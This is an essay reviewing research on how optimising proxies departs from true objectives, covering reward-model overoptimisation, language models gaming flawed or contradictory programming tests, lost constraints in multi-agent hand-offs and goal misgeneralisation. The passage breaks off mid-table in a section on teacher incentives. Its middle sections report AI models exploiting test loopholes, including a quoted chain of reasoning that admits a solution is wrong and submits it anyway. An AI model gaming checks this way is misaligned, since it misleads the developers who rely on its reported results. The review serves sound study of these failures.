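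In one case, agents controlled a car joining a highway from a side road. The true reward was for short journeys, while the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the side road and left it there. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If merging brings all ten to 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If the tenth car stays stopped and the others travel at 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the tenth car never completes its journey. Testing only small networks would have given no warning of this behaviour.

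Except in the merging example, Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, even where optimising the proxy reduced the true reward.

The experiments also varied capability in three other ways, with a few of the proxies. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying did no harm as networks grew but did harm when training went on for longer, so the effect of a proxy can depend on which kind of capability increases.

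For four proxies, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. With one of these proxies, the agent was rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised their scores.

Two of the five failures depend heavily on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward includes the political damage from restricting people before they can see that anyone is ill. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as a failure because the true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, though many patients would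 prefer the larger network's treatment.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Developers of language models often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then use the reward model as a proxy to optimise a second model, the *policy*, which writes the answers. Measuring how far optimising the proxy goes wrong would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This gold model stood in for the full objective. For the proxies, they trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on labels the gold model produced.

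They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the policy generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. For both, they measured optimisation pressure by the KL distance between the optimised policy and the original. This is the average, over answers from the optimised policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it comes to ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0 for a single answer, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for 60,000.

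Let *d* be the square root of the KL distance. The gain in gold score then follows these curves:

- Best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets the early gain and *β* sets how fast it erodes. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at *d* = 2 with a gain of 1, which takes about 150 answers. The gain falls back to zero at *d* = 4, which takes about 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

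If the proxy's only error were normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. The gold score fell instead, so Gao and colleagues suspect the extremal mechanism. For example, longer answers may be better in the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Larger reward models gave higher peak gold scores and slower declines afterwards, but a larger reward model is a better proxy, not a more capable subsystem. Policy size is the relevant variable for Manheim's claim, and Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters under the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but it did not over-optimise more. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy score and gold score. The larger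 policy also moved away from its starting point no faster than the smaller one.

This fits the reading of Manheim on which the gap does equal harm at every level of intelligence. But the support is weak, because there were only two model sizes, and Gao and colleagues say that none of their models was powerful enough for adversarial strategies. The comparison also holds KL distance equal, and with it optimisation pressure. If intelligence does harm mainly by adding pressure, the comparison would miss most of that harm.

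Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate that replacing the proxy with a freshly trained one *k* times during reinforcement learning would raise the gold score by *βd* log *k*. They did not test this estimate, but it agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that regular updates can help.

The gold model is itself a stand-in. It was trained on the choices of people who may have picked answers that only looked good, and a policy that produces such answers would seem to improve. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture and may make the same errors, so the experiment could understate the damage from optimising against a proxy.

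### More data, more pressure

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's verdicts served as the gold standard, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that a crude regularity in the proxy can more easily mislead a less capable subsystem.

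Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of more preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on up to 300,000 comparisons and let it choose from up to 8,192 answers. The best gold score grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the score were strictly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxies, log *M* fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

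Their theory puts a limit on how much true reward anyone can gain over the starting policy:

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

In this formula, *σ* is the spread of true quality among answers, *K* is the allowed KL distance, and *p* is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the question asked. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, so raising *K* above 8.7 does not raise the limit any further. Doubling this threshold requires roughly squaring the amount of relevant data.

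The limit holds for every way of using the comparisons, so the missing information caps the result however intelligent the optimiser is. This supports Manheim better than the results from the two policy sizes do. But the theorem assumes that the comparisons are the optimiser's only source of information about which answers are good. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of text about what people like. Aouad and colleagues' experiments don't test whether it infers unstated wishes from that text, because they used only one policy size.

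A larger proxy isn't always safer. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs in which one answer had been doctored to exploit typical weaknesses. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of doctoring. These models come from different families with different training, whereas Gao and colleagues' proxies differed mainly in size.

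### Training language models on flawed tests

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained language models on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. One loophole is that a solution can return an object that counts as equal to anything. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured the true result. Beigi and colleagues count a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

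In the main run, which used a 14-billion-parameter model, the score on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. By the end of training, about 65% of solutions were hacks.

They trained four sizes of model from the same family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and noticed that the larger models began to reason explicitly about the tests and how to satisfy them. This suggests that the same gap may do more harm when the subsystem is more capable. Gao and colleagues may have seen no such effect because their policies could do little except drift towards whatever the proxy overrated. A model has to think of the trick of returning an object that compares equal to everything, and a small model may rarely do so.

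The 14-billion-parameter model also got better at recognising hacks. Beigi and colleagues showed it the same set of hacked solutions at different points in training and classified its reasoning about them. The share of hacks it defended as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200, when it called 74% incorrect. In one example from late in training, its reasoning admits that the problem remains unsolved and continues, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." The model hacked more and more even as it got better at distinguishing the task from the tests, so recognising the difference did not lead it to adopt the full objective.

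Repairing the tests had mixed results. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes partway through, the model switched to the third, which then accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks. Basing the reward on the complete tests instead cut the hack rate from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But when they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps on the complete ones, the hack rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. An engineer who fixes problems case by case can stop the behaviour, but the model may still be able to exploit the flaws.

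*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar turning point in several smaller models, which began cheating at about the time their true reward stopped rising or started to fall. The timing doesn't show whether models cheat once they run out of honest improvements or cheating displaces honest work.

### Tests that contradict the task

A hidden test can show that a program is wrong, but not whether the model exploited the visible tests or made a mistake. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They took problems from two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs in real software projects) and LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), and altered the tests to contradict the written task. A test might expect 3 where the task requires 2. In a second version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicts it. They instructed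 the models to follow the written task and, if the tests were flawed, to stop and explain why. A model that passes has therefore almost certainly departed from the task.

GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On the conflicting tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. GPT-4.1 passed so rarely that two full sets of runs produced only 13 cases. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one altered value.

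Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, though Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. The measure counts only *successful* cheating, so a weak model that tries to fool the tests and fails gets the same score as one that refuses. Part of the trend may therefore reflect skill rather than willingness. Their finding that models cheat more on problems whose original version was easier supports this explanation.

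Unlike the subsystem in Manheim's premise, these models were given the objective by the engineer, who also told them which source to trust when the two disagreed. The models failed because they did not adopt the objective.

A model's cheating rate also depended heavily on the conditions. On the puzzles with conflicting tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but left o3's at 33%. On the SWE-bench problems, letting a model hand the problem to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, though the models then did worse on the ordinary problems. These are the kinds of practical fix nostalgebraist had in mind, and on this benchmark several of them mattered more than the choice of leading model.

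### Why comparisons between models disagree

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 systems, from a small file reader to an operating system. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was larger.

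Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. Some of the gap clearly is reward hacking, as when one agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an honest programmer who lacked the skill to make the features work together would also show a gap, so a stronger model may close it just by being better at the job.

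Greater capability makes both honest solutions and exploits easier to find, which probably explains most of the conflict between *ImpossibleBench* and *SpecBench*. *ImpossibleBench* removed the honest solutions, so only the effect on exploits could appear. In *SpecBench*, an honest solution always existed, and stronger models came closer to it.

When Zhao and colleagues let the agents keep revising their programs, the gap remained and the worst cases often grew, so more effort did not have the same effect as more capability. The gap also grew with the size of the system. The worst gap was 21 percentage points among systems of under 10,000 lines of code, and it reached 100 points among those above 25,000 lines.

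If models turn to exploits when honest work gets too hard, a strong model will look safe on tasks that are easy for it. Other studies partly support this:

- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, for most of five models playing text-based games, hacking increased with the difficulty of the task.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) finds less hacking among the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models, but cannot rule out that the hacking has moved to harder tasks.
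- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models which almost never exploited shortcuts on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

People tend to delegate harder jobs to more capable helpers, so a test that holds the task constant while capability rises may miss failures that occur in use.

Training can also affect how often a model exploits shortcuts. Thaman tested 13 models on office-like computing tasks that offered shortcuts, such as a file containing the answers. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. R1-Zero's developers then relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on examples to imitate. Size therefore can't explain the difference, although Thaman notes that the two training pipelines differ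 in more than one respect. Simple changes to the environment, such as removing access to the answer file, cut exploits by 88% across the benchmark without reducing success at the tasks.

Weak and strong models usually differ not only in capability but also in which company's training methods were used, and often in the generation of those methods. For this reason, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of scale from differences in hacking rates between models. Beigi and colleagues avoid most of this problem because four of their models differ in size but come from one family and were trained on the same proxy. However, their experiment covers only programming problems with three known loopholes.

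## Experiments on filling in what was left unsaid

If other subsystems can fill in missing instructions as the carpenter does, they could close much of the specification gap, and how smart they are would matter a great deal. Language models are a good test of this because they have learned about what people want from an enormous amount of text. Since 2025, several groups have given them incomplete instructions and measured how much the models fill in.

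### The same errand for a stranger and a colleague

Suppose a manager writes a note, "Get lunch for Thursday's meeting." The note is enough for a longtime colleague, who knows that twelve people usually come, that one of them can't eat nuts, and that the food has to arrive before noon. A temp on his first day knows none of this, so the manager would have to write him a much longer note to get the same lunch.

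The length of the message depends on how many possibilities the receiver can't yet rule out. If the errand involves ten details, each with two options that look equally likely to the temp, there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible lunches, and the manager has to send him 10 bits. If the colleague already knows eight of the details, only four lunches remain possible, and the manager has to send her 2 bits. The proofs by Nisan and Segal and by Marklund and colleagues give such large numbers partly because their receivers, like the temp, know nothing useful about what the sender wants.

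In practice the colleague will be fairly sure of most details, but not certain. If she guesses each of the ten correctly 90% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets the whole lunch right on 35% of errands. At 99% per detail, that rises to 90%. So a receiver can be good at guessing each detail and still fail most jobs that depend on all of them.

The manager also has to know what the colleague knows. If someone's allergy came to light only yesterday and the colleague hasn't heard about it, she will confidently order the usual food, whereas the temp might have asked.

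*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that research on communication and linguistics treats underspecification, or leaving things unsaid, as a common feature of human language.

### Requirements that a prompt omits

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from existing prompts, brainstorming and mistakes that models had made, and the researchers kept only those that at least one of three human annotators considered important. Each prompt stated only ten of the twenty requirements for its task.

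Models met a requirement 22.6% less often on average when it was left out. But in 41.1% of cases, the model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply under particular conditions, such as a warning about the weather. Of the three models tested, the reasoning model o3-mini had the highest share, at 44.7%, about a fifth higher than Llama 3.3 70B's.

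The stronger model's better results support the objection to Manheim, but much of this "guessing" may be habit. A model that starts every answer with a summary will satisfy the developers who want one, even though it hasn't inferred what any of them want. Yang and colleagues think companies have probably trained the most common format preferences into their models.

A model's default behavior can also change without warning between versions. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. A developer who relied on that unstated preference would have had to notice the change without a written requirement to check against.

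Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew, with accuracy dropping by up to 19%. Yang and colleagues got better results from an automated search for the requirements worth stating. Like the manager with the colleague, the search left out what the model didn't need to be told, in this case the requirements it already met. This made prompts 43% shorter, and accuracy was about 4.8% higher than with the standard methods. However, the search needs a test for every requirement, including those it leaves out, so somebody must already have the complete list. It therefore can't help an agent that doesn't know its own objective.

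### Asking instead of guessing

A receiver that is unsure can ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 reports of real software problems, which GPT-4o rewrote with much less detail. It compared how many problems coding agents could fix with the full report, the short report, and the short report plus a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

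Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most by asking questions, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%. Haiku did about as well on this measure as Sonnet 3.5 despite being a worse programmer, so a model's ability to benefit from answers doesn't depend only on its programming ability. The researchers had to make asking compulsory because, without an explicit prompt, the models proceeded with the information they had.

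The questions didn't always help. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files needed changing, received the answer, and then searched the code for the same files. It solved 52% of the problems where it had obtained file locations and 55% of the others.

Larger jobs leave more to ask about. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real commissions on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but must then write the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every acceptance test on 67% of the tasks. Li and colleagues also tested two cheaper models without any questions and with the complete requirements. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between those two success rates for one model and 52% for the other.

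In a similar setting, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build AI agents for simulated businesses whose representatives gave details only when asked. The best model, Claude Opus 5, drew out 65% of the relevant requirements, while people doing the same job with an AI assistant drew out 83%.

Even when an agent is willing to ask questions, they do not always help. According to *Asking What Matters* (2026), a useful question must be about something that affects the outcome, and a typical user must be able to answer it. The paper adds that extra questions can bring in irrelevant information that cancels their benefit. The simulated client in *SWE-Clar* can always answer because it has the complete requirements, and another model checks each reply before the agent sees it.

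Real clients often can't answer clarifying questions because they don't know the answers either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself.

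They then built 64 tasks in which the user does not know some of the requirements, or is wrong about them, but an agent can discover them all by reading the project's files or running its code. In one, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks the agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost, so an agent that follows the instruction exactly will charge customers twice.

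Each task has five requirements, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. The agent can ask the user questions. If its work falls short, the user describes a visible problem, such as a double charge, and the agent tries again, up to four submissions in total. The table gives success rates for these tasks and for those of Li and colleagues.

| Study and model | Incomplete instruction | After questions or complaints | Complete instruction |
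|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 23% | 61% |
| Liu and colleagues, GLM-5.3 Flash | 11% | 31% | 78% |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 30% | 64% |
| Liu and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 22% | 59% | 75% |

Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash have a higher rate in the middle column with a client who knows the answers than with a user who can only report what went wrong. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but we would expect such a difference if many questions have no one to answer them.

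The rates in the first column are low partly because, as in the lunch errand, meeting every requirement is less likely than meeting any one of them. On its first submission, Kimi K3 met 69% of the individual requirements but met all five in only 22% of the tasks.

### What survives a hand-off

An AI model can also delegate. In a *multi-agent system*, a lead model, often called an orchestrator, splits a job among other models and writes their instructions. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) had human experts study failed runs from seven such systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their breakdown as 41.77% specification issues, 36.94% misalignment between agents and 21.30% problems with checking the result. In a later version of the 2025 study, with 1,642 runs, the category closest to specification, renamed "system design issues",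 accounts for 44.2%.

The category accounts for over 40% of failures, but the share caused by incomplete instructions must be smaller. The category also covers agents that disobey instructions they received, repeat steps they have finished, or don't realise when to stop.

Other studies describe the missing information more directly. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of simulated office work, found that agents repeatedly delegated tasks without passing on information the other agent needed. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) found that information is also lost on the way back to the lead model. An agent may not report that it failed to find something, and the lead model may reject what the agent does report. In one run, the agent correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* appeared in 2016, but the lead model overruled it in favor of 2022, the date from its own memory.

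Srivastava and colleagues measured one such loss. In their system, the lead model learns that attached files arrive in a field called "file_data" and must pass that name to the sub-agent that writes the code. They checked 18 builds per model to see whether the sub-agent received the name.

| Model | Builds in which the name was lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 |
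| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 |

In one of these builds, the lead model paraphrased the description, and the sub-agent wrote a program that looked for the file under "content", "data" and "b64". These were sensible guesses, but all were wrong, so the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review. A more capable lead model helped, but a more capable sub-agent would hardly have done so, because nothing about the task implies one arbitrary name over another.

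Another simple engineering fix is to put the name in a file the agent can read. When a single agent had such a file, none of the three models tested this way ever failed to open an attachment. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the sub-agent one too. The single-agent result supports nostalgebraist's case-by-case approach, at least for details someone has already identified.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that a sub-agent as strong as the lead model added no errors, but that errors increased as the sub-agent got weaker.

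*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous loss, in which the information reaches the receiver but no longer as an instruction to stop. In its tasks, a reviewing model correctly identifies that an action is forbidden, for instance that a document can't go to an outside company without security approval. A second model writes a hand-off, and a third acts on it. The researchers varied how the second model wrote the hand-off and ran each version 48 times.

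| Type of hand-off | Constraint lost its force | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Light summary | 25% | 0% |
| Ordinary hand-off | 100% | 54% |
| Compressed over several steps | 100% | 83% |
| Aggressively compressed over several steps | 100% | 79% |

The versions differ in framing as well as in the number of steps, and a single model response simulated all the steps, so the table doesn't show the effect of each additional hand-off. It does show that checking only the outcome can miss the loss of constraints. After a light summary, a quarter of the constraints were no longer binding, but no forbidden action followed.

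The hand-off often still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. Restoring the full statement of the constraint reduced forbidden actions from 85% to zero. In a related comparison, adding only a label that said to stop reduced them from 81% to zero, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73%. The receiver usually did not treat the missing approval as a reason to stop unless the message said so, and a few words were enough to say it.

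These figures probably understate what an agent would work out without the instructions used here, which told the acting model to treat the hand-off as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding. When Sun and colleagues instead gave it a general instruction to check for authorisation, it requested the forbidden action in only 1.6% of runs, although the hand-offs were as damaged as before and the specific warning still never reached it.

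### Knowing what is wanted and acting on it

A subsystem that infers the full objective must still adopt it. Li and colleagues froze each agent's conversation with the client and used it twice, once to write the software and once to answer questions about the requirements, so they could compare what the agent understood with what it built. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the 512 requirements, depending on the model, the agent answered correctly but wrote code that failed. These failures don't necessarily reflect unwillingness, since an agent can understand a requirement and still make a programming mistake.

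Liu and colleagues come closer to separating knowledge from skill. After a user complained about a problem, the leading models failed to fix 40% of the violated requirements within the next two submissions. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the instruction stated them outright, so they were mostly able to do the work. Typically, the agent fixed the fault the user had described but missed the rule behind it, as if the colleague, having heard that one guest can't eat nuts, replaced that guest's dessert but ordered nuts again the next month.

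To find out what goes wrong, Liu and colleagues also went through 100 failed attempts:

- In 25, the agent made up its own rule in place of one that the project documented, and kept to it.
- In 21, a test that the agent had run itself displayed the violation, but the agent never changed its work accordingly.
- In 11, it fixed the reported instance only.
- In 10, it followed the user's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

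Most of the rest were breakdowns, such as endlessly repeating the same action, which mainly affected small models.

In the 21 cases the evidence was in front of the agent, which makes them the best candidates for cases where an agent knew the objective but did not adopt it. But an agent can overlook a line of output, and nothing suggests that these agents preferred a different outcome. In the experiments with flawed programming tests, by contrast, models reasoned explicitly that a solution was wrong and submitted it for the reward. Greater capability might well fix inattention, but it is less likely to remove a preference for the reward.

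### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The gap can also appear when the instruction is correct, if the training examples leave out something important. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations of this. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, as the researchers intended, but during training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end.

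Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. It is a visible example of the worry about mesa-optimisers, although the failure can occur even in an agent that doesn't search through plans.

Every training level was consistent with both "get the coin" and "go to the end", so more training on the same levels would not have shown the agent which goal was right. A person would have guessed correctly, because people know what coins are for in games, but the agent did not know this.

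*Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) says that goal misgeneralization requires either too little variety in training or a proxy that correlates with the intended goal until conditions change. It proposes adding feedback from a language model, which may have background knowledge the agent lacks. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a separate estimator that can reject bad targets for agents that set their own. Both remedies rely on another component to detect the mistake, so they depend on the information available to that component.

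Greater skill alone may make a subsystem more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with separate models of how the world works and what is rewarding. Improving the world model should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but it explains why better knowledge of the world can increase the harm a subsystem does, while better knowledge of the goal can reduce it.

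### How much of the gap inference closes

Liu and colleagues also ran each model with a prompt that told it to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing. This literal version behaves much like the subsystem in Manheim's argument. Comparing it with the normal version and with a model given the complete instruction gives a rough estimate of how much lost performance a model recovers by inferring what was left out.

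On its first submission, Kimi K3 met 34.7% of the requirements when it followed the instruction literally, 68.8% when it treated the instruction as evidence of what the user wanted, and 92.2% when it had the complete instruction. Inferring what the user wanted therefore closed 34.1 points of the 57.5-point gap between the literal and complete conditions, or 59%. It closed 27% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna, 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 36% for the median of the eight leading models.

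A small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, met 9.1% of the requirements either way, so inference did not help it, although it could meet 41.9% with the complete instruction. This is evidence against Manheim if he meant that no subsystem can make up for what it wasn't told. Inference seems to help only above a certain level of capability. Above that level, capability explains less, since Kimi K3 closed about twice as much of the gap as GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate planning phase did not help either. The planners tended to stop investigating too early, and two of the three models tested met fewer requirements than before.

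The tasks also favour inference because Liu and colleagues made sure that the project contained the answer to every missing requirement. Outside a benchmark, the manager may have told nobody about yesterday's allergy. A subsystem can't infer such a fact from the information it has, and at best it can realise that it should ask.

Models also inferred missing requirements better on software tasks than on research tasks. With the partial instruction, the leading models met 56% to 81% as many requirements as with the complete one on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% as many on research tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that a violated software requirement often shows up when the agent runs the program. Research requirements concern things like controls and measurement ranges, and an experiment without a proper control group still runs and gives the agent a result that looks like any other.

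## Field studies of organisations and engineering programmes

People are a useful test of Manheim's claim because they are far more capable than most subsystems and usually know roughly what the organisation wants. A teacher knows that children should learn to think as well as pass exams, and a clock assembler knows that the clocks should keep time. Both may still follow whatever measure decides their pay, much as some language models recognise that a solution is wrong and submit it anyway.

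### Why a weak incentive can beat a strong one

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked why many employees earn a fixed wage when economic theory suggested that employers should tie pay to results much more often than they do. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measured tasks makes people work harder but also draws their attention away from the rest.

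In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer pays a fixed amount plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured performance. The worker chooses the effort that gives the highest pay after subtracting a personal cost *C*, which covers things like fatigue. The employer then looks for the *α* that does best for both of them together, counting the benefit *B* of the work, the cost *C*, and the worker's dislike of an unpredictable income. If the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

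*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Double subscripts on *C* denote second derivatives, so *C*₁₂ describes how much harder one task gets when the worker does more of the other. *σ*² is the noise in the measure and *r* is the worker's aversion to risk. The numerator is what the employer gains on the measured task minus what it loses on the unmeasured one. Noise reduces the bonus further.

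Suppose a teacher with no bonus spends 10 hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and 10 on critical thinking, which no test measures. Changing those hours by *a* and *b* respectively costs the teacher ½*a*² + ½*b*² + ½*ab*. An hour of basic skills is worth 3 to the school, and the test has no noise. With a bonus of 3 per hour of basic skills, the teacher moves to 14 hours of basic skills and 8 of critical thinking.

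| Value of an hour of critical thinking | Net gain from a bonus of 3 | Best bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 |

If critical thinking is worth more than 6 an hour, the best bonus is negative, so the school should pay the teacher to do less of what the test measures. The result also assumes that the two tasks compete for the teacher's effort. If teaching basic skills makes critical thinking easier to teach, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for one improves both.

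The model assumes the teacher does some of the unmeasured work for no extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is realistic, because people enjoy working up to a point. Without that assumption, the model would predict that a teacher on a fixed wage does no teaching.

Their most extreme example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. If the builder can switch hours freely between speed and detail, even a tiny bonus for speed makes the builder neglect detail entirely. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and is willing to do what the owner asks. The owner can therefore explain the full objective in words, and the builder will follow it as long as no reward competes with it. Real workers probably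 respond more gradually, as the teacher does.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe ways to keep strong incentives. An employer can put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and pay a bonus only for the first. It can forbid competing activities instead of paying people to avoid them, which resembles nostalgebraist's idea of restricting an output channel. Or it can let the worker own the part of the value that nobody can measure, as restaurant chains like McDonald's do with franchisees, who own their businesses and keep at least 90% of sales after royalties. Managers of the company's own restaurants typically get no explicit bonus, which in the model stops them from raising this year's sales at the expense of the restaurant's future.

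### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

The argument about teachers was hypothetical in 1991, but Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) tested it in a randomised trial. In 1998 a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 primary schools in western Kenya, chosen at random from 100 that needed help. The prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical monthly salary. The programme ran for two years, and schools won prizes for high average scores on the district's exams or for the biggest improvements.

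The charity had anticipated that teachers might cheat. To stop schools from pushing weak pupils out, it counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave absent pupils a score of 15 in most subjects, less than the 25 they would probably get by guessing. It ignored anyone who enrolled later, to keep schools from recruiting strong pupils.

The researchers also gave pupils separate exams that had no effect on the prizes. In the second year, these exams mostly asked pupils to write in an answer, while the district's exams were almost all multiple choice. The table shows how the prize schools differed from the other 50 that year.

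| Outcome | Difference in prize schools | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
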